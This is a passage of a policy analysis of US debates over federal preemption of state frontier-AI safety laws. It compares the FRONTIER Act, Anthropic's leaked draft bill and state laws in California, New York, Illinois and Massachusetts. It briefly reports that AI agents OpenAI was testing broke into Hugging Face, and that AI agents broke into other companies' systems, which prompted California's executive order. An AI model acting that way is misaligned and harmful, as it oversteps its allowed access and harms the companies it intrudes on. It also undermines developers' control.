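| Institute for Law & AI (Bullock) | Judged it harmful on balance unless narrowed | Called it the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction, with some flaws |
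| AVERI | Its US policy director had "some concerns" | Called it the strongest federal proposal; wanted state laws kept until replacements were ready |
| Public Knowledge | Opposed it | Backed it |

Most of these groups, then, objected more to the breadth of preemption than to preemption itself. Encode's opposition to the 2025 moratorium fits that reading. According to Encode, Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, warned at the time about deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate both.

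But praising the bill did not always mean accepting its preemption clause. Knapp, who supplied one of the July statements, wrote in August that Congress should judge a framework on whether it improves oversight, "not on whether it resolves every question about federal-state authority". He feared that the fight over preemption would keep the rest from passing. Leaving preemption out would satisfy almost everyone in the table, but the companies that want it would lose their main reason to support the bill.

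ARI's objection to immediate preemption would be easier to answer. Carson says the market of private auditors will take years to set up, and AVERI's proposal would cover those years, even under a ceiling.

The praise collected in the July release did not include statements from the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. These groups may have been neutral, still deciding or never contacted by Trahan's office, so their absence does not mean that they opposed the bill.

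### Groups that find the federal duties too weak

A narrower preemption clause would not satisfy everyone. In *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”*, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said that GAAIA would create a "weak and convoluted regulatory state" and let AI companies do what they want "with impunity". Weinberg complains that the draft responds to job losses by funding a study. He would consider taxing AI use to support displaced workers. The June signatories say that the draft would not force any company "to actually make its product safe" or to keep a dangerous product off the market.

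That last criticism also applies to the state laws, which mainly require disclosure, reporting and, in Illinois, audits, so it is more a reason to protect the states' power to pass stronger laws than to defend their current ones. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders partly address the criticism, because the government could use them to stop a dangerous release. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the developer would still make the first decision, by weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Carson doubts that companies with a "strong incentive to release risky AI systems" should make that judgement.

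Some people, like the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill, want the government to halt the most advanced development. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. In the debate over preemption, its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, responded to the White House framework in March by saying that Big Tech and its allies were "desperate to stop states from regulating AI". That framework had no safety duties for frontier developers, and he made the statement months before either House bill appeared, so it does not show what the institute would accept in exchange for preemption.

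People who want a halt have a particular reason to oppose Section 9(b), because it would bar states from using a licensing system to impose a pause. Yet the same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend a model's development, and its incident reports could supply evidence for doing so. That is far short of a general halt, but advocates of a halt could still make use of the power even if they had opposed Section 9(b). Trahan's November outline would suit them better, because it adds audits of recursive self-improvement and would let states keep stricter rules.

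## The case for narrow preemption, matched subject by subject

One-for-one preemption is a middle option between broad preemption and none. Congress would override state law on a subject only when it set federal duties on that subject. Charlie Bullock has made the fullest case for it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also says it wants narrow preemption. But when a draft of its own federal bill leaked in October 2026, safety advocates attacked it, and even Bullock thought it was a step back from the FRONTIER Act.

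### Bullock's verdict on GAAIA

Bullock called GAAIA's federal duties the best framework for frontier safety that anyone had publicly proposed. But he thought the draft as a whole was "net-negative as written" because its preemption clause reached far beyond those duties.

His objection was partly political. State laws on chatbots and children have powerful supporters. A bill that might override those laws and offered nothing on child safety would give these supporters a reason to fight it, however good its provisions on frontier models.

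Bullock also worried that broad preemption would block stronger state laws in the future. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass frontier safety laws, and he regards the existing ones as a foundation for stronger ones. As the risks become harder to deny, he expects state legislatures to pass measures that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Without those measures, the country might be left "indefinitely" with rules that Congress wrote for 2026. "Indefinitely" is a little strong for a clause with a three-year sunset, though Congress could have renewed it.

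Bullock would have accepted a clause that overrode only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, in exchange for robust federal rules on the same three subjects. He called that "a very reasonable compromise". He wrote that if the sponsors believed their clause was already that narrow, they could say so in a clarifying amendment. He predicted that most of the AI safety community, and some other opponents such as child-safety advocates, would then support the bill or stay neutral.

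The FRONTIER Act was close to what he had asked for, and several of GAAIA's critics, though not all, came to support it, as he had predicted.

Bullock was also impatient with people who rejected GAAIA outright. The House Democrats' AI commission had complained that the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment". He asked which bill did, since most other federal proposals were far less ambitious. He wanted critics to either help fix the draft or introduce a serious alternative, because without legislation the executive branch would keep improvising, as it had with Fable 5.

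### Preemption that reacts to experience

Before either House bill existed, Bullock (2025) argued in *AI Federalism* that Congress should divide authority over AI gradually, over years, and override fairly narrow categories of state law in reaction to events. He was responding to the Republican attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and he based his argument on the history of technologies such as aviation and electricity. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise conclude that Congress need not settle the division all at once.

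His main reason is that nobody can foresee the problems well enough to divide them between the states and the federal government. States have the best claim to regulate local matters of health and safety, and the federal government has the best claim to regulate interstate commerce and national security. But many problems involve both, and Congress cannot assign a problem sensibly before it knows what the problem is. A ten-year moratorium would have required Congress to assign problems in advance for nearly every use of AI.

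Bullock draws two rules from this for writing a preemption clause. The first is that the clause should cover the same subjects as the federal policy. If Congress protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required transparency from frontier developers, it could override state laws on those two subjects, including the matching sections of California's SB 53. A more comprehensive federal system might justify a broader clause, but frontier safety duties would not justify overriding state rules on self-driving cars.

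The clause should also cover relatively narrow and well-understood categories of state law, so that Congress knows what it is removing. Bullock accepts that Congress can sometimes remove state rules without replacing them, as it did with airline fares and routes in 1978. But Congress should do so only after deciding that neither the federal government nor the states should regulate the matter in question.

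He concedes a case for acting early, because premature state regulation can set an industry on a bad path that is hard to leave. In late 2025 he considered that danger speculative, since the state AI laws in force placed no significant burden on developers. He also thinks the federal government would ideally do most of the regulation of frontier AI.

Gradual preemption would require Congress to return to the subject repeatedly. If Congress did not, a company facing a bad state law might wait years for relief, so developers have good reason to prefer a broad clause at the start.

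The FRONTIER Act follows Bullock's first rule more closely than his gradual approach. Its preemption clause roughly matches the federal duties it creates, but the clause has no sunset and would override Illinois's audit law while states have almost no experience with such audits. The Commerce Department could still change the federal duties without a new statute, because the bill gives it broad power to write rules. Anthropic's draft bill omitted almost all of that power.

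### Anthropic's conditions for preemption

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the company has held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ten-year moratorium in 2025 and proposed a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

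In June 2026, about a week after GAAIA appeared, Anthropic published a proposal to Congress called the Advanced AI Framework. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House bills. They would cover developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The framework listed four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that accelerates AI development.

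Preemption under the framework would be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. States would keep authority over child safety, consumer protection and anything else outside the federal safety law. Under the framework, Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

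The Fable 5 order came two days later. The company had asked for a law allowing officials to block dangerous models, and officials had now blocked one of the company's models without such a law.

### The draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework".

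The draft would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

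Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model, and no other federal agency or official could halt one independently.

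The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

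| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
| State orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not expressly barred | Barred |
| Outside evaluators | Government licence for those who judge the largest companies' safety measures | Registration, with no licence |
| Federal power to write detailed rules | Broad | Almost none |
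| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Anthropic's draft was stronger in some respects. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on the risks of automated AI research. Bullock liked its requirement that developers continuously employ auditors. He also thought it gave those auditors better access to information, though he saw constitutional problems in how it did so.

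### Safety advocates' reaction

Bullock was among the milder critics. In posts collected in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with offering more than other leading developers had. But he thought a new bill should go further than the FRONTIER Act, because political momentum had moved towards safety since July. He was especially surprised that the government would not license auditors, because he expected auditors to compete to please their clients, as under Illinois's law.

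Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected most to the combination of two provisions. States would lose the power to suspend a dangerous model, and the federal government would find its own power very hard to use. Before a judge could act, the Commerce Department would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The draft would also require the judge to weigh the harm of stopping the model, but not the harm of letting it run. Calvin concluded that the country would be less protected than under existing law.

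That comparison matters because states are already trying to use this power. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for court orders against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. They also want to stop the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Nobody knows whether a judge will agree, but Anthropic's draft appears designed to prevent state courts from issuing such orders when the reason is catastrophic risk.

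Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that under Anthropic's own condition, the draft should not have included preemption at all. He considered it weaker than the June framework. He also considered it weaker than some state laws in its reporting deadlines, the risks it covered and its treatment of models that a company uses only internally.

Zvi thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Bullock offered a more sympathetic version of the same explanation. The provisions Anthropic had weakened most, rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, are the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. This fear was reasonable after the Fable order. It could justify having a court decide on suspensions, but it does not explain why state courts, which a president does not control,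 should lose the power to order them.

### Cimino's reply

Cimino answered the critics publicly within days, on four points, and Zvi responded to each.

Cimino said any preemption clause should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the trade should produce a national policy generally stronger and broader than individual states could achieve. He said the draft left child protection, whistleblower protection and common-law liability to the states, and favoured the states where its language was ambiguous. But he accepted that the wording needed work, and said Anthropic would make clearer that states kept an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Zvi thought this was better than defending the clause but still unacceptable, because the federal standard on offer was not "very strong".

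Cimino also cited federal preemption on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents. These are awkward examples for him because preemption in both fields comes with extensive federal regulation. Bullock made this point about medical devices in 2025, writing that the breadth of the preemption was proportional to the intricacy of the federal rules. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would let evaluators certify themselves.

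Cimino said that courts should act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Cimino considered this a substantial power that needed safeguards against abuse, but said the standard for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. Zvi replied that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be irreversible. He noted that even for workplace hazards, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. He wanted officials to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act's provisional suspensions work.

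Cimino added that the draft did not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with press reports that no other agency could halt a model under the draft. Both could be true if the bar on other agencies covered only orders based on catastrophic risk, but then officials could avoid the court by giving a different reason for an order, as they could under the FRONTIER Act.

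Cimino's third point was that the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion came directly from California law, though he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. Zvi said the thresholds had always been a compromise and that recent events had exposed their weakness. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so Zvi argued that such an attack would not trigger anything under the draft, even though a developer should clearly have to report it.

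He is probably right about the power to block a model but wrong about reporting. According to Cimino, the draft required a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which fits the Hugging Face attack well. Reporting under the FRONTIER Act doesn't depend on the casualty figures either. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the act's four triggers for an incident report require no harm.

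Finally, Cimino said Anthropic had updated its proposals after the summer's incidents. They would now let a court halt a dangerous model that a developer was using only internally, as well as one it had released. Zvi called this a big improvement on earlier rules, though the FRONTIER Act had already allowed it in July. Cimino said the company was still working on stricter incident reporting, rules for evaluators, and ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. In the coming months it would also explore how the government could adjust the pace of frontier development across the industry.

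### A draft bill as an opening demand

Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill. The draft left out some of what the company wants in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legislative language.

Zvi accepted that a company circulates the law it is asking for, not its ideal law. But a draft can become a template or an anchor for negotiations, and he took this one as evidence that Anthropic was content with a compromise he would reject. If the first offer already contains concessions, later bargaining will probably weaken it further.

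A sponsor who starts with auditor licences in the bill, for example, can defend them or trade them for something else. GAAIA's wide preemption clause had given its sponsors the same kind of room to concede. If Anthropic leaves licences out, opponents can say that even the company best known for warning about AI does not think they are necessary.

An opening demand can also be too high to attract a sponsor. Cimino said some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about any bill that did not constrain regulation at the state or federal level, so a draft without preemption might not have found one. That risk was a good reason for Anthropic to include some preemption, but it does not explain the weak federal duties. Three Republicans had already sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went further than Anthropic's draft by including licensed auditors and a suspension power.

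Zvi thought the timing made it worse. He feared that Congress would pass a bill like this in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress, while Republicans still held both chambers. The FRONTIER Act was a compromise from a period when safety advocates were weaker, and he saw no reason to offer its central trade again just as they were gaining power. As further evidence of that shift, he cited a report that Meta had withdrawn $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms.

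### Anthropic's position after the midterms

Anthropic told reporters in October that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company does not appear to have published new bill text by early December. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a client summary by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the October terms on 5 November.

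The company did change its public position. On 30 November Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for federal legislation:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- control over the pace of frontier development.

The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Audits could also block deployment of an unsafe system, which would give evaluators more influence than they had in the October draft.

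Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He added that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Zvi quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and strongly agrees.

This is a large change from the October draft, which would have set a ceiling on three subjects. It came eleven days after Trahan proposed floor preemption, when Democrats were about to take over Congress, so the essay may reflect what had become achievable as much as a change of mind. "Primarily" and "most areas" allow for some ceilings, which Amodei did not list in the passages Zvi quotes. Until Anthropic publishes bill text, we can't tell whether its floor would cover audits or a state's power to suspend a model, the two points on which Cimino had promised changes.

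### What "narrow" leaves undecided

Bullock, Cimino and Zvi all say that preemption should be narrow, but they disagree about which subjects it should cover. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on frontier safety and leave child protection to the states, which Bullock thinks is about right. Zvi sees room for federal preemption on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models, the most dangerous subject, where he thinks states most need freedom to respond. Bullock thinks that subject is the one that most needs federal expertise.

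Matching subjects also doesn't guarantee that the federal duties are any good. Read literally, the ban on state suspension orders in Anthropic's draft is one-for-one preemption, because states would lose a power to suspend models and the federal government would gain one. Calvin complained that the federal power would be much harder to use. Likewise, the draft would have replaced Illinois's audit law with a federal audit requirement that had no licences and almost no way to add rules later.

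Bullock's conditions rule out such a trade, because he asked for robust federal regimes and for preemption only of state laws that Congress understands well. No state court is known to have suspended a frontier model, so Congress has no experience with which to judge that power. But "robust" is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic could claim in good faith to have met that standard.

A floor would remove the guesswork, but the companies would gain little from it. If Congress keeps a matched ceiling instead, safety advocates will have to rely on a federal agency to strengthen the rules as AI changes. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". The FRONTIER Act would do this if the Commerce Department used its power to write rules.

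## What concessions have bought in state legislatures

Congress has not yet traded preemption for a safety law, but state legislators have bargained over frontier AI safety since 2024. Their bills show what sponsors gave up, whom those concessions satisfied, and whether the dropped provisions came back.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to build in a way to shut it down, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). Michigan Public (2024) reported that it would also have made developers liable for harm. Ball and Rozenshtein reported that by June the bill's critics included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

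In July Anthropic wrote to the Assembly that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company did not want the state to police safety practices before anything had gone wrong, and it saw no need for a new regulator. It preferred to let the threat of lawsuits after a catastrophe push developers to be careful. Wiener accepted much of this in August:

- The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for careless safety practices unless they had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
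- The bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division to regulate developers. A smaller Board of Frontier Models, inside an existing agency, took over part of its work.
- Developers no longer had to certify their safety practices under penalty of perjury.
- They had to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance" that none would happen.

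Many of the bill's provisions remained. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity, and the board would have had to approve regulations before they took effect, according to a comparison of drafts by LegiPlex, a legislation tracker.

On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. No other large developer that had opposed the bill came closer to endorsing it after the amendments. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz stayed opposed, while Elon Musk came out in favour, as the trade publication Legal Dive reported. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

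In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. None of the August amendments addressed this. Wiener had negotiated with a company that could offer support, but the decision was Newsom's, and his stated objection was different. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi thought the bill's demands were already modest, since its safeguards mostly required having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

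### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025), their June 2025 report recommended keeping SB 1047's whistleblower protections and did not mention a kill switch. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, likewise protected whistleblowers and left out the kill switch. It also dropped the liability rules, and required developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

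Safety advocates were among the bill's sponsors. A California Assembly analysis names Encode Justice (now Encode), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. At that stage the bill still allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer as the technology changed.

The bill then shrank again. A September analysis by the California Assembly (2025) lists what its author had removed or narrowed "to address opposition concerns":

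- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- coverage of companies with between $100 million and $500 million in revenue;
- the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, which became an annual report to the legislature by the California Department of Technology;
- coverage of models below the computing threshold;
- several definitions.

The same committee had passed the earlier version by 10 votes to 0, so these concessions were not needed to win its votes. SB 1047 had also passed the legislature easily. In California the obstacle was the governor, and opposition from companies mattered mainly because it might persuade him to veto a bill.

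The companies behaved differently this time. Wiener had appealed directly to the large developers, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI did not, but rather than ask for a veto, it asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European rules. Newsom signed the bill that month.

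SB 53 is the best evidence that concessions can win a law. Wiener gave up nearly everything the companies had disliked in SB 1047, and Newsom, who had vetoed that bill, signed the new one within a year. But Newsom also had a report from his own experts, which he had lacked in 2024, so the concessions may not fully explain why he signed. Not all of SB 53 was weak. According to the reposted report, it requires developers to publish their safety plans, whereas European law has companies send theirs privately to governments.

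### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still under discussion. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took no official position on the RAISE Act but complained that it was so broad it could endanger "smaller companies". State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its two main sponsors, replied that he had written it to exclude them, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*.

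Governor Kathy Hochul waited six months and signed the bill in December, after the sponsors had agreed to amend it.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with Hochul in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
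| Main test for coverage | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| State oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The largest loss was the ban on dangerous releases, the only provision in the bill that could have kept a model off the market. The maximum fines fell by 90%, to amounts that would be negligible for a company with billions in revenue.

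However, New York's sponsors kept a reporting deadline much shorter than California's 15 days and gained an office with some power to write rules. California's legislators had removed a narrower rulemaking power from SB 53 three months earlier. Bullock thinks New York could in theory use this power to demand better safety frameworks, but he doubts a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as rigorously as the US Commerce Department could.

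### Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois's SB 315, which passed in 2026, brought back the audits that California had dropped. It will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. According to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, the auditor mainly checks that the company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. The auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe. This limited scope may explain why OpenAI now recommends the Illinois law to other states.

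Massachusetts went through a similar loss and recovery within one session. A 2025 bill by Senator Barry Finegold would have required a kill switch for the highest-risk models, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's summary. In July 2026 the state Senate considered frontier safety in a large economic development bill. The committee's version had safety frameworks but no audits, only a commission to consider them, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Senator Rush then offered an amendment that went further than any state law.

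The amendment, published as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), reuses key phrases from the Illinois audit requirement and adds two duties. Large developers would publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 180 days. They would also hire outside evaluators at least every 120 days to test the models and judge the developer's own risk report. Evaluators would have to assess whether the models could automate AI research, and would publish their findings with limited redactions. If no other funding existed, a developer could pay its evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result.

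The Senate passed the whole bill on 23 July. Ryan reported that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts one to taking the engine apart every few months. According to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, OpenAI wrote to the negotiators on 18 and 19 August asking them to copy Illinois, and Google objected that no testing standards existed yet.

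Google's objection is stronger. The evaluations would start on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the date the act took effect to publish standards for evaluators. Fowler's complaint about delay has less support in the text, because the evaluations follow a calendar and the amendment does not make a company wait for one before releasing a model. Ryan adds that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

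The proposal was still undecided at the end of November. The House had passed a different economic development bill, so six negotiators from the two chambers had to agree on a compromise. Governor Maura Healey had not included the safeguards in her own plan. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported on 16 November that the talks were continuing and that lawmakers had until 5 January 2027 to finish and vote. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the week of 23 November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). Safety rules inside a housing and jobs bill have a good chance of passing with it, but negotiators can drop them without endangering the rest of the bill. Leicht described this risk for frontier clauses in other people's bills.

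### California returns to what it dropped

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The laws help build a market of auditors but don't appear to require developers to hire one, since Newsom asked later that month for advice on imposing that requirement.

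The request was part of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he issued on 18 September after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. It set deadlines in May and December 2027 for putting the new auditor laws into effect. It also told state agencies to report by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers;
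- having those organisations verify the safety documents that developers must file;
- requiring a kill switch and checking regularly that it works;
- making developers report more kinds of loss of control over a model.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both fought over SB 1047, submitted proposals that the Russian technology site iXBT described in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. OpenAI, which had opposed the 2024 bill, now wanted the law to require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose. It disliked the word "switch" because a developer might need to stop a training run, isolate one agent or cut off a model's internet access. It also pointed out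 that developers cannot always shut down copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

OpenAI also accepted independent technical tests of models, on top of an annual compliance audit. It wanted the tests triggered by serious risks that appeared during training, testing or internal use, rather than held on a fixed schedule. That is still a considerable move from August, when it told Massachusetts to require nothing beyond the Illinois audit.

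Anthropic asked for risk reports every six months and a state-run pooled fund to pay evaluators, so that developers would not pay their own. It also proposed letting the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once an independent check had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. In 2024, Anthropic's main complaint about SB 1047 had been that the state could act before any harm occurred.

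The timing of this proposal is awkward for Anthropic. Its submission to California was dated 15 October, and the next day Politico reported on the company's draft federal bill, which would have barred states from suspending models over catastrophic risk. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic wanted states to hold the power only until Congress acted, but then California would be setting up an authority that Anthropic's own bill would soon remove.

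The state's report went further than either company. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a shutdown themselves if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline safety standards and could cap recursive self-improvement.

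The report also proposed licensing auditors and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, urged the legislature to pass the recommendations immediately. His group had backed SB 53 despite losing the audit requirement, and a year later it was asking for much more than audits.

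None of this was law by the end of November. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his staff had drafted a bill and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January if the work is unfinished.

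### Utah, Virginia and Colorado

Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah was milder than the Illinois law, since it required no audits and gave developers 15 days to report an incident. It passed a House committee without a dissenting vote. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

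Fiefia could not have saved his bill by giving up provisions. The White House objected to states regulating AI companies at all and asked for no changes, so a weaker bill would have been open to the same objection. Wiener had something to trade because his opponents had objected to parts of his bill.

Federal pressure also delayed legislation in Virginia. Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who chairs the legislature's joint technology committee, had said that Trump's threat to withhold federal broadband money stopped the state from regulating AI in 2026. WVTF's *Delegate* (2026) reported that by October he was promising to regulate it in 2027. He would not say exactly what had changed, but federal officials had announced in August that they had approved all the projects in the broadband programme, so there was less money left to withhold. Virginia's plans concern chatbots, children and privacy more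 than catastrophic risk. The state's experience suggests that a federal threat can delay legislation for a year without changing what legislators want.

Opponents can win concessions even after a bill becomes law, as they did in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law requiring many businesses that use AI to assess their systems for bias. The legislature then postponed the law's start date, and in 2026 rewrote it as SB 189 before it had taken effect. The original law concerned discrimination and covered many companies that only used AI, so it had more opponents than a frontier safety law would. Still, a sponsor who refuses to compromise before the vote may have to compromise before the law takes effect. California's SB 53, which included more concessions from the start, took effect on schedule.

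### The bills compared

The table shows the final version of each bill that has passed or failed, and the latest version of the others. Dashes mark points left out of the comparison.

| Bill | New liability for catastrophic harm | Outside audits | Incident reports | Penalties | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Yes, for failing to take reasonable care | Annual, from 2026 | 72 hours | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | A court, at the attorney general's request |
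| California SB 53 (law, 2025) | None | None | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (law, 2025) | None | None | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, 2026) | None | Annual, on compliance | Required | — | None |
| Utah HB 286 (died, 2026) | — | None | 15 days | — | None |
| Massachusetts Senate text (undecided, 2026) | — | Annual, on compliance; evaluations of risk every 120 days | — | Civil action by the attorney general | None |
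| California recommendations (November 2026) | — | Continuous, by licensed bodies | 48 hours | — | State officials, by immediate order |

SB 1047 was the strongest of the finished bills, but it failed. The three laws are weaker in nearly every column of the table, and only Illinois's comes close on audits. Sponsors therefore gave up a lot to get their bills enacted. Whether those concessions were worthwhile depends partly on what the laws have done.

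### How developers have complied

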